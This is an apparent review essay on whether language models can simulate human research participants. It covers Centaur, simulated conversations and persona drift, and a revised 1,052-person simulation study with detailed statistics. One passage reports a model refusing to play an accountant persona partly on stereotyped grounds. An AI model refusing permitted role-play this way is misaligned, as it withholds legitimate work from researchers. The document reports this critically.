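In one original scenario, somebody cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him". Changing one letter to make this "to shave him" raised people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) but not of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns almost the same (3.86 and 3.81).

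| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Disagreement among people can't explain the drop. Roughly 187 people rated each version, so the human averages are precise, and the ceiling for predicting the average ratings of the reworded versions is about 0.99.

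However, the high correlations in the first column were never strong evidence, because almost all the original scenarios were clearly good or clearly bad, with average ratings near +3 or −3. A rule that gave every good deed 4 and every bad deed −4 would also correlate at 0.99 with the human averages. The reworded scenarios fall mostly in the middle of the scale, where a rater has to work out how good or bad something is.

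Centaur did no better than Llama, so training on 10.7 million choices gave it no visible advantage. It reacted to the rewording more than the GPT models did, but its ratings moved only a little over half as far as people's. Some of the new scenarios are strange, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and few researchers would need to simulate those. All four models are also old, and current ones would probably distinguish shaming from shaving. The results still refute the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment, and Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against people again for every new use. Their broader advice, that psychologists should not use language models as participants, rests more on their theoretical argument that models generalise to similar text rather than similar meaning than on these results.

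### Whether Centaur uses the task

Several critics suspected that Centaur's accuracy comes from shortcuts. People tend to repeat their choices, so a program could predict many of them from earlier ones without using the instructions or the options. Xie and Zhu reported in 2025 that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when the transcript contained only the person's choices, and Liu and Ding reported the same for transcripts without the instructions. Each pair tested four experiments.

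Oh and Gobet replied with a larger test. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 by nearly the same method, and several of these matched their own copy of Centaur. They then removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments and measured how much of the learned information remained:

R = (ln k − penalty on the reduced transcript) / (ln k − penalty on the full transcript)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the penalty for guessing evenly among them. R is 1 if the model's penalty is zero and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

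| Transcript | R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without the instructions | 0.84 |
| With vague words such as "some points" in place of what the person saw and won | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a list of the options | −0.26 |

The models' predictions depend little on the instructions, as Liu and Ding found, but a great deal on what the participant saw and won. The models also passed a test with shuffled transcripts. Shuffling the earlier questions hardly affected predictions of which of three objects people would judge the odd one out, because the order carried no information. It did affect predictions of choices between money now and money later, where each offer depended on the last answer.

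This is good evidence against the claim that the models ignore the task, but it doesn't show that past choices contain little information. The models were trained on complete transcripts, and a negative R means that they did worse than guessing, which suggests that the altered text disrupted their predictions. To find out how well a shortcut could work, researchers would need to train a new model on the choices alone and test it on the same experiments. Oh and Gobet also found that the choices were enough to preserve accuracy on the two experiments from Xie and Zhu's study in which each choice follows from earlier ones.

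Oh and Gobet found a clearer limit when they tested the models on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. Only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best ordinary language model, which had a penalty of 0.869, whereas all fourteen beat it on Psych-101 itself. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are, but only in the kinds of experiment that the training covered.

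### Prediction and theory

Another objection would apply even if Centaur predicted every choice perfectly. The 2024 version called Centaur the first foundation model of human cognition, meaning a general model that researchers can adapt to many uses, and both versions present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that it leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur isn't general in the way its 160 experiments suggest, because it does the same task in each of them, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, whereas a person who plays a slot machine and then memorises a list does two different tasks.

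Schröder and colleagues also cite Bowers and others, who argued in 2025 that Centaur can behave in ways no person would because it lacks human cognitive limits such as a small working memory, and that it is unclear how anyone could extract a psychological theory from Centaur.

Binz and colleagues partly answer that last point in the *Nature* paper. They took an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In the cases they describe, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert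 liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting and trusting the best expert, and the fit improved to 71.7. The new rule is a short formula that psychologists can understand and test, and Centaur was used only to identify which choices were predictable. Binz and colleagues evaluated the rule on the same participants whose choices had suggested it, so it still needs a test on other people.

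## Simulated conversations: contradiction, misunderstanding and interruption

Each remark in a conversation depends on earlier ones, so a simulated conversation may not fit together even if every remark sounds natural. Researchers simulate conversations to train teachers and therapists, to test chatbots on artificial users and to explore how a meeting might go. Real people contradict themselves, mishear, dodge questions and talk over each other, so a simulated speaker who never does so isn't humanlike, though researchers often assume that more consistent speakers are better. Some contradictions are clearly faults. For example, a simulated patient who denies having any drug allergies and later describes a severe reaction to penicillin is no use to a medical student.

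### Rewarding consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, try to fix a real problem. Models that play a depressed patient often turn cheerful after a few turns, as if the therapist had cured them on the spot. One suspected cause is the training that makes models helpful and pleasant. The researchers measure consistency in three ways, with a second model as the judge:

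- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the speaker's lines that fit the persona.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that conflict with none of the speaker's earlier lines.
- Question-and-answer consistency is the share of questions about the persona, such as whether the patient is comfortable in crowds, that have the same answer in the conversation as in the persona.

The prompt-to-line score is the share of lines that fit the persona, so a patient with 20 fitting lines out of 30 scores 0.67. Abdulhai and colleagues used this score to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, by reinforcement learning. The judge rewards each line that fits, and training makes similar lines more likely. The score rose by 58.5% in the role of a chat partner, 20.6% for a student with a preferred way of learning and 37.6% for a patient. In their comparison of untrained models, Llama scored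 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66 in these roles. If the training started from those scores, it raised them to about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90.

Abdulhai and colleagues did not measure how real patients would score, so the training aims for the maximum score of 1 without evidence that people reach it. A simulated patient who gradually feels better, or who admits late in the conversation to drinking more than she first said, would lose reward. They acknowledge that their method treats identity as fixed and may penalise justified changes of mind. It is also unclear how far people share a notion of consistency that a model could learn. Pairs of human raters agreed on about 73% of the dialogue snippets according to the paper's table, but its text gives 69%.

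### Thirty more turns of a real meeting

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, start from the opposite idea, that a simulated conversation should contain such faults about as often as a human one. Their test, CoCoEval, uses transcripts of 300 business, academic and government meetings and debates. A model receives a description of the participants, a summary of the conversation so far and the last 30 turns, then writes the next 30 turns for all the participants. The human reference is what the participants actually said next. Since the same meeting could easily have gone differently, Kamoi and colleagues compare averages over all 300 conversations instead of expecting each simulated continuation to match the real one.

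The researchers count ten behaviours, including contradiction, misunderstanding, interruption and evasion. In a meeting about a remote control, saying that the device runs on one battery and later that it needs two is a contradiction. Assuming that the device has buttons after a colleague has said that it has only a touch screen is a misunderstanding. An interruption cuts off another speaker mid-sentence. A politician who answers a question about higher taxes with "We are focused on supporting working families" is being evasive.

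The table gives the average number of turns showing each behaviour in a 30-turn continuation, as counted by OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the simulated continuations one turn at a time, either with a plain prompt to imitate the participants or after further training on human conversations.

| Behaviour | People | Plain prompt | Trained on human talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
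| Evasive answer | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Logical contradiction | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The judge found no interruptions, misunderstandings or evasive answers in the 9,000 turns GPT-4.1 wrote with the plain prompt. People gave about 370 evasive answers over the same number of turns. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that plain prompting produces far too few of these behaviours. That is true of most of them, but GPT-4.1 repeated itself and padded its remarks more than people did. Both faults nearly disappeared when it wrote all 30 turns in one go.

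In one real product meeting, the team spent much of its 30 turns discussing whether a remote control has to point at the television and whether carpeted walls would block the signal. GPT-4.1's continuation, written in one go, had the team choose the chip and the buttons, set deadlines and wrap up the meeting, despite an instruction in the prompt not to finish the conversation.

### Asking for faults, and training on them

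Kamoi and colleagues then gave the models a list of the ten behaviours and instructions to include them about as often as they had occurred earlier in the conversation. They summarised the effect by having o4-mini rate the consistency of each conversation from 1 to 10.

| Source of the conversation | Plain prompt | Prompt with the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one turn at a time | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1, all 30 turns at once | 9.5 | 9.3 |
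| GPT-5.1, one turn at a time | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.1, all 30 turns at once | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, one turn at a time | 9.8 | 1.5 |

The human conversations scored 5.2. The same instruction made GPT-4.1 far too inconsistent when it wrote one turn at a time, but had almost no effect when the model wrote the whole continuation. This is probably because a model writing single turns receives the list of faults 30 times and may act on it nearly every time.

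GPT-5.1 came close to the human score, but partly because it kept repeating one fault. In one of its simulated academic meetings, a student suggests adjusting some probabilities and the professor replies that this isn't the idea. Another student then suggests much the same thing, and the professor corrects the misunderstanding again. A conversation with one recurring fault can get the same overall score as one with a normal mixture of small faults.

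Training GPT-4.1 on 1,450 real conversations gave it an even better overall score of 5.3, almost identical to people's. But the model repeated itself about five times as often as people and gave redundant information about six times as often. In one meeting, three participants took turns agreeing with each other, saying "Exactly", "Yeah, that makes sense", "That's right", "Alright" and "Okay". Real meetings are full of such remarks too, but somebody eventually says something new. A model that continues from its own output can presumably get stuck because, after several agreements, another one becomes the most likely next turn. A setting that discourages the reuse of words reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

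Cleaning the human transcripts may account for some of the excess repetition. Before the comparison, Kamoi and colleagues had o4-mini remove fillers, broken sentences and unnecessary repetitions from the business and academic transcripts, so these contain less repetition than the original speech. This probably can't explain the whole gap, since the trained model also repeated itself much more than people did in the debates and government committees, whose transcripts did not go through this clean-up.

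Training still looks like the most promising of the three methods. It recovered nearly three-quarters of the evasive answers and about half of the interruptions, and it made evasion most common in the government committees, as it was among people.

### How far to trust the counts

Five doctoral students marked the same behaviours in 36 conversations, some by people and some by GPT-4.1. Kamoi and colleagues then checked whether the students agreed with one another, and with the automatic judge, on which conversations had more faults. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

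| Behaviour | Correlation among students | Correlation of judge with students | Turns marked by students (average) | Turns marked by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 0.73 | 0.67 | 33.4 | 12 |
| Repetition | 0.37 | 0.61 | 18.4 | 23 |
| Evasive answer | 0.36 | 0.66 | 16.8 | 38 |
| Unclear intent | 0.21 | 0.67 | 9.8 | 42 |
| Logical contradiction | 0.21 | 0.04 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.00 | 0.21 | 4.6 | 6 |

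The evidence on contradictions and misunderstandings is weak. The students hardly agreed on which conversations contained them, and the judge's count of contradictions was almost unrelated to theirs. Both behaviours are rare, so a correlation based on 36 conversations is very uncertain, but the judge's individual decisions also seem unreliable. In the remote control meeting, a designer agrees that carpet on a wall would absorb the light, and soon afterwards says that walls reflect infrared light. The judge marked this as a contradiction, although the designer clearly meant walls without carpet.

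The result for interruptions is much more reliable, and the true gap between people and models is probably larger than the table of behaviours suggests. The judge found only about a third as many interruptions as the students did. It found none in the human business and academic meetings, perhaps because the clean-up had removed the unfinished sentences that show where someone was cut off.

The judge errs in the opposite direction on evasive and unclear remarks, marking two to four times as many as the students did. People's true rates are therefore probably lower than 1.24 and 1.35, but they would still be well above the plain model's zero.

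The results also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning found no interruptions in the 36 conversations, but marked 79 turns as redundant where the students marked about 10. The absolute frequencies therefore mean little, although a large difference between human and simulated conversations under the same judge is still informative.

### People who don't fit their type

A person can also seem inconsistent because they have traits or opinions that rarely go together, such as being extroverted but preferring to stay at home. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether simulated people stay consistent, by design doesn't count these combinations as contradictions.

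Models sometimes refuse to play people whose traits seem contradictory. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models personas with 26 attributes each. One model, HER-32B, rejected as contradictory an accountant who had no education, was highly neurotic and was not very agreeable. The objection to the education was reasonable, since few accountants have none. But the model also objected that such a temperament might not suit a stable accounting career, which is just a stereotype. Xiao and colleagues give this as an example and don't report how often it happened.

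Models that accept the role tend to exaggerate it. Xiao and colleagues compared the personality scores of personas assigned high and low levels of the same trait. For every model that followed the assigned levels closely, the gap was more than 6 times the standard deviation within the groups, and for Qwen3-32B it was 13.7 times. They compare this with gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations between ordinary groups of people, but those groups weren't chosen for being high or low on the trait. It would be fairer to compare people with high and low scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4 times the standard deviation within each third. The simulated gaps are still clearly too large, so a persona described as neurotic is apparently neurotic in almost every answer.

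The same problem arises with opinions. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) studies people such as a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. In its data from Pew surveys, 60.72% of answers differ from the most common answer in the person's group. A figure this high can arise even when every opinion is ordinary. If a group splits 40/35/25 over three options, 60% of its members differ from the most common answer.

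Chu and colleagues trained small models to hold on to unusual opinions, but some of the simulated people still collapsed into "a single, consistent mode". They suspect that their training reward for consistency also penalizes real contradictions. Averaged over seven topics, the trained models predicted 38% to 41% of answers correctly, up from 27% to 29% before training. Always giving the group's most common answer would be right about 39% of the time across the whole dataset. The comparison is rough, because they tested the models on only part of the data, but it suggests that the models may not have learned much about individuals beyond what is typical of their group.

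### Human inconsistency and drift

People's inconsistencies have causes. A climate activist may support nuclear power because it emits little carbon. A witness may change her story because she is embarrassed, or because a question reminded her of something. Even without knowing the reasons, a researcher can look for patterns. In the CoCoEval transcripts, people gave 2.56 evasive answers per continuation in one set of government meetings and only 0.04 in another, perhaps because committee members question ministers in the first and planners present projects in the second. Interruptions were concentrated in one of the two sets of debates. A simulation that spread the same number of evasions and interruptions evenly over all meetings would match the averages but miss these differences between meetings.

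Persona drift is a different phenomenon, in which a model gradually stops behaving like the character in its prompt. One proposed cause is that the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Another is that training for agreeable answers draws the model back to its usual manner. Either would tend to make characters more alike, whereas people who change their minds don't all move towards the same personality.

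In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) observed drift in recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, a simulated student with ADHD told a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a standard questionnaire, and the researchers measured drift as movement away from the first ratings. No method eliminated drift, but repeating the whole persona during the conversation reduced it by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Specific instructions, such as to show more of a symptom that had faded, reduced it by 87%. However, the program that wrote these instructions had access to the same symptom ratings used to measure drift, so it could optimize for them directly.

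Symptoms can become less visible for reasons other than drift. *Stable Personas* (2026), an earlier study of the same kind, notes that a conversation may move to topics that give a character fewer chances to show its traits, and that models may rate longer texts differently. Leins and colleagues dealt with the second problem by showing the raters only the latest four turns. They did not rule out the first, and a reminder would bring symptoms back whatever had made them fade. Conversations of the same length between real students with ADHD and a friend would show how much fading is normal.

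Asking a model about its character is a poor way to detect drift from an assigned persona. In *Stable Personas* and *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models kept describing the persona accurately in questionnaires while observers saw it less and less in their behaviour. A trainee teacher sees only the behaviour, so a simulated pupil that passes the questionnaire could still give the trainee misleading practice.

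Models also make mistakes about facts that people rarely get wrong. Kim and colleagues questioned 63 people and eight groups of simulated people for 50 turns, asking follow-up questions about their lives, checking their claims on the web and finally repeating the opening questions. In the paper's example, a simulated professor has two children at the start and none at the end. No simulated group matched the people's combined score for avoiding contradictions, getting facts right and giving the same answers when asked again. The two groups that used specially trained models scored lowest, and one of them used the consistency-trained model from Abdulhai and colleagues. The training may not be the cause, because five of the other groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a far stronger model, and the score also drops when a speaker avoids questions.

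People can therefore be less consistent than models in a meeting but more consistent about their own lives. A simulation should keep fixed whatever a real person would keep fixed, such as the number of their children, and vary what a real person would vary. How much variation it needs depends on its purpose. An exam for medical students works best if every candidate meets the same patient with the same story. But somebody who practises chairing meetings with the polite colleagues that GPT-4.1 simulates will get no practice at handling interruptions.

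Tests of chatbots need simulated users who are inconsistent in the way people are, too. Kamoi and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the user in 25 long conversations with a chatbot. By the judge's count, real users misunderstood something 0.48 times per continuation, compared with 0 for simulated users, and persistently disagreed 0.92 times, compared with 0.20. A chatbot could do well with these simulated users and still handle a confused or stubborn customer badly. Developers could reward a simulated user for matching the rate of misunderstanding in real customer conversations, once human annotators can agree on what counts as a misunderstanding.

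## Simulating 1,052 people who were asked twice

How consistent a simulated person should be depends on how consistent the real person is, and few researchers question the same people twice to find out. Park, Zou and colleagues did so with 1,052 American adults in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). Their thorough revision, published in November 2026, uses the same people's answers but a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

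Each participant first talked aloud for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It read out questions from a script that sociologists had written for another project, beginning with a request for the person's life story, and made up follow-up questions. Park and colleagues chose a script from outside their team so that they couldn't tailor it to the tests that followed. The tests were 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American life and opinion, a 44-question personality inventory, five economic games for real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the tests.

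To simulate each person, the researchers gave the model information about them and up to four questions at a time, and told it to answer exactly as that person would. They compared five kinds of information: a few demographic details (age, gender, race, ideology and party), a paragraph the person had written about themselves, the person's other survey answers, the interview transcript, and the survey answers and transcript together. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that simulates human behaviour.

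### From 85% to 92%

The 2024 version became known for its 85% accuracy figure. *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that the simulations matched people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own two weeks later. Imam still cited the figure in November 2026. The simulations, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used only the interviews, matched 68.85% of answers, while people repeated 81.25% of theirs. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.85, the retest-normalised accuracy, which is easy to misread as 85% of answers correct.

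For the revision, the researchers dropped 27 of the 177 questions because the interviewer had asked nearly the same thing, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up. On the remaining 150, GPT-4o's normalised score with the interviews was 0.83. Opus 5.5 raised it to 0.88, and adding the person's other survey answers raised it to 0.92. The researchers also replaced the normalised score as their headline result with plain accuracy, reported next to people's own consistency.

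They also corrected several programming errors. The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.98 between the sizes of the simulated and real effects in the five experiments, but one script had inflated an effect by a factor of about 23. The corrected correlation is 0.68.

### What the division hides

On the 150 questions, people gave the same answer both times in 79.5% of cases. Always giving the most common answer to each question, which requires no information about the person, matches 59.3%. The table shows two ways of putting these numbers on a scale. The normalised score divides accuracy by 79.5%. The share of the gap is

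(accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

so it is 0 for somebody who knows only the most common answers and 1 for a simulation that matches people as well as they match themselves.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5, self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Opus 5.5, demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
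| Opus 5.5, other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 49% |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A score of 92% doesn't mean the simulation almost reproduced the person, because a predictor can score 75% without any information about that person. Even picking options at random, which is right 35.2% of the time, would score 44%. The division does correct for people's inconsistency, but a score of zero means never being right, and no sensible predictor is that bad. All the useful predictors therefore fall in the top quarter of the scale.

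The share of the gap separates them much better. The demographic simulation, the method behind most silicon samples, is hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. A conventional statistical method given the same five details and about 840 other people's answers to each question reached 62.1%, so the details contain slightly more information than Opus 5.5 used.

Park and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 with no information about the person. On 200 participants, the demographic simulation matched this generic one 75% of the time and the real person only 61% of the time. The simulation given the interview and the survey answers matched the generic one 64% of the time and the person 73%. This is further evidence that the richer simulations reflect the individual to a real extent and the demographic ones mostly don't.

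### Whether people's consistency is a ceiling

Both scales use 79.5% as the top, but the noise ceiling can be higher. For correlations, the square-root rule gives a ceiling equal to the square root of the retest correlation.

On questions with ordered answers, such as "too little", "about right" and "too much", the participants' retest correlation was 0.76, so the ceiling is about 0.87. The best simulation reached 0.64, which is 0.84 of the retest correlation but 0.73 of the ceiling. Park and colleagues also allow for the small variation between runs of the simulation, and get 0.74. On yes-or-no questions, the same correction lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.82.

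The square-root rule doesn't apply to percentages of matching answers, because their ceiling depends on how the changes are spread across people, as in the 60/40 example. People repeated 88.4% of their answers to the 52 yes-or-no questions. If their leanings stay fixed, the ceiling is between 88.4%, if all the changes come from people who answer at random, and 93.8%, if everyone departs from their leaning equally often. The best simulation matched 83.8% of answers, about 5 to 10 points below the ceiling.

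A simulation can therefore beat the retest without being perfect. The GPT-4o simulations did so on the question about the participant's mother. They matched 97% of the first answers, whereas people repeated their own answer only about 92% of the time. The simulations presumably matched so many because most people had just given the answer in the interview.

People may also remember their earlier answers. Park and colleagues compared their retest with earlier estimates by Hout and Hastings, who used GSS interviews held two years apart and separated measurement error from real changes of mind. On 131 shared questions, the average correlation over two weeks was 0.81, while Hout and Hastings had estimated a reliability of 0.73. Memory probably explains part of the difference, and so may the switch to an online form. Park and colleagues conclude that the retest, if anything, overestimates how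 predictable a single answer is, but this doesn't quite follow. Even if the true reliability is 0.73, the highest possible correlation between a prediction and a single answer is √0.73, or about 0.85, which is still above 0.81.

The timing of the answers also favours the simulation. The interview, the survey answers in the prompt and the answers to be predicted all came from the first round, while people's retests came two weeks later. A bad mood that week or a misread scale may therefore have affected both the prompt and the answers to be predicted. When Park and colleagues scored the best simulation against the second round instead, its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic simulation's accuracy hardly changed. If the most common answers match both rounds equally well, the best simulation's share of the gap drops from 67% to about 56%. That is probably the fairer figure,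 since it measures the simulation's accuracy over the same interval as people's own consistency.

The best simulation was also much more consistent than the people it simulated. When the researchers ran it twice on 200 participants, it gave the same GSS answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the participants themselves. GPT-4o was less accurate, but it repeated its answers 79% of the time, about as often as people did. A simulation can therefore be better at predicting people's answers and worse at matching how often they change them.

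### What the interviews add

Some of the simulation's success comes from finding the answer in the transcript. By Opus 5.5's own count, a person's interview stated the answer to 10.5% of the 150 questions and implied it for another 31%. For example, a participant who had been on disability benefits for about 17 years had no supervisor at work. The interviews covered facts and self-descriptions well but political attitudes poorly. Other survey answers were better for attitudes, which explains why combining them with the interviews added about three points.

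The interviews probably didn't need to last two hours. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each one, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the model relied much more on what people said than on how they said it.

A conventional statistical method, gradient-boosted trees, did about as well as the best simulation. Given each person's other survey answers and demographic details, it matched 72.6% of answers. But it had to be trained on about 840 other people's answers to each question, while the simulation used none. When trained on only 200 people, the trees matched 69.8%, about the same as the interview simulation. The simulation therefore has the greatest advantage on questions that nobody has asked yet.

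For a question that an earlier survey has asked, the old results predict the distribution of answers better than simulation does. Park and colleagues compared the public 2022 GSS with their own participants on 132 questions. The average total variation distance from the participants' answers was 0.071 for the old survey and 0.106 for the best simulation. But the simulation matched 71.8% of individual answers, while predicting the old survey's most common answer for everyone matched 56.3%.

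### Eight distortions

A simulation that predicts individuals fairly well can still misrepresent the group, so Park and colleagues measured eight ways in which the simulated group differed from the real one. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, by training it further on participants' interviews and answers, and tested it on people whose answers they had left out of the training.

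| Distortion | What the number measures | Demographic details | Interviews and surveys | Fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | Gap between simulated and human item means, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Variance compression | Simulated spread divided by human spread | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Distributional distance | Steps along the scale the average answer must move to match people's distribution | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
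| Over-constraint | Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Dimensionality collapse | Share of the variation that one underlying dimension explains | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of the correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Effect-size inflation | Simulated experimental effect divided by the human effect | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
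| Hyper-rationality | Excess towards the choice that earns most, in five games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

For each row, the researchers calculated how far the richer information closed the gap between the demographic simulation and the human value, as a percentage. For example, the spread rose from 0.70 to 0.87, which closes 57% of the gap to 1. The median across the eight rows is 53.5%, and 69% for the fine-tuned model. The zeros in the last column are a slightly too strict target, because people's own second answers had a mean bias of 0.03.

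Over-constraint, dimensionality collapse and ideological sorting all describe simulated people whose opinions are too consistent with one another. In the demographic simulation, knowing that somebody is conservative is nearly enough to predict their views on guns, abortion and government spending, but real conservatives disagree with each other about these issues far more often. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found the same excess coherence among simulated Lithuanian employees.

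Not all of the distortion comes from the language model. The gradient-boosted trees also narrowed the spread, to 0.85 of the human one, and made the correlations between questions 1.45 times too strong. The best simulation made them 1.74 times too strong, so the language model accounts for only a modest part of that excess. A low over-constraint score can also be a bad sign. The simulations based on self-written paragraphs had weaker correlations than the best simulation, but Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, since these simulations were the least accurate about individuals.

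Newer models don't necessarily reduce the distortions. GPT-4o's demographic simulations kept 94% of the human spread, compared with 70% for Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate.

Inflated effect sizes cause the most obvious practical problem. In one of the five experiments, participants imagined being a typist with either plenty of power over clients or little, and decided whether to offer a free sample of their work. Power had a modest effect on real people, about a third of a standard deviation. In the demographic simulation, all 513 simulated people in one condition chose the same option, and only 1 of 539 in the other condition did. The best simulation was less extreme, but its effect was still about five times the human one. A researcher who used it to plan the experiment would recruit 8 people per group instead of the 145 needed for an 80% chance of detecting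 the real effect. With 8 per group, the chance would be roughly 10%.

Fine-tuning does not remove this distortion from every experiment, even though the median ratio is exactly 1.0. The ratios for the separate experiments were 2.0, 0.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2, and the 0.0 means that the model predicted no effect where people showed a clear one. A model can also score well on this measure by failing to reproduce effects. One fine-tuned on demographic details alone had a median ratio of 0.0 because it eliminated three of the four clear effects. That counts as closing 86% of the gap, because 0 is much nearer to 1 than 8.2 is.

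On the survey, fine-tuning with interviews and survey answers raised accuracy to 75.2%, closing 79% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and the retest. The version with only demographic details reached 62.2%, so nearly all the benefit came from knowing more about the individuals. But like the trees, the fine-tuned model had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting. The result shows how much better a simulation can be on a familiar questionnaire, but it is much weaker evidence about a new one.

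### Hyper-rationality in the economic games

The remaining distortion concerns the five games, in which participants could win up to 10 dollars. In the dictator game, a player divides 5 dollars with a stranger who has no say. In the trust game, a player has 3 dollars and may send some to a stranger. The amount sent triples, and the stranger decides how much to return. Participants played both roles, which count as separate games. In the public goods game, four players each have 4 dollars and may pay into a pot that is doubled and shared equally, so a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they pay in. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 6 dollars if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 2 dollars and the other gets 8.

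Someone who cared only about money would give nothing as dictator, return nothing in the trust game, pay nothing into the pot and always defect. But as the sender in the trust game they should send everything, because participants returned 47% of the tripled amount on average, and sending is profitable when more than a third is returned.

For each of the five games, Park and colleagues measured how much closer the average simulated choice was to the most profitable choice than the average human choice was. They counted the difference as zero if the simulated choice was further away, then averaged the five results. The demographic simulation scored 0.042 and the best simulation 0.043. The participants' own second round scored 0.013, so people moved slightly towards the profitable choices when they played again. By this measure, richer information didn't help.

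Hyper-rationality is a somewhat misleading name for what happened, as the choices in three of the games show.

| Game | Choice that earns most | People | Demographic details | Interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, share sent | 100% | 68% | 54% | 52% |
| Public goods, share paid in | 0% | 74% | 56% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share who cooperated | 0% | 64% | 98% | 70% |

In the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, the simulated players were further than people from the earnings-maximising choice. They were much closer to it than people only in the public goods game, where the difference was 18 points. Averaged over the five games, that difference contributes 0.036 of the total 0.043, and the rest comes from the dictator game and the returns in the trust game. So the simulated players were closer on average only because the measure ignores the games where they were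 further away.

A simpler explanation is that the model has a default way of playing. With no information about the person, Opus 5.5 sent 50% in the trust game, paid in 50% in the public goods game and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The demographic simulations stayed close to these defaults. Interviews and surveys moved the simulations towards human behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but hardly at all in the other two games. When Park and colleagues counted errors in both directions, the richer information closed 42% of the gap, almost all of it in the prisoner's dilemma.

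The fine-tuned model had almost the same hyper-rationality score, 0.044, for nearly opposite behaviour. It sent 90% in the trust game and contributed 90% in the public goods game. Sending more than people do counts as hyper-rational because sending was profitable, and the excess of 22 percentage points divided by five gives 0.044. Its overgenerosity in the public goods game does not affect the score. An average of this kind doesn't show whether simulated players are too selfish or too generous, so it is better to report each game separately.

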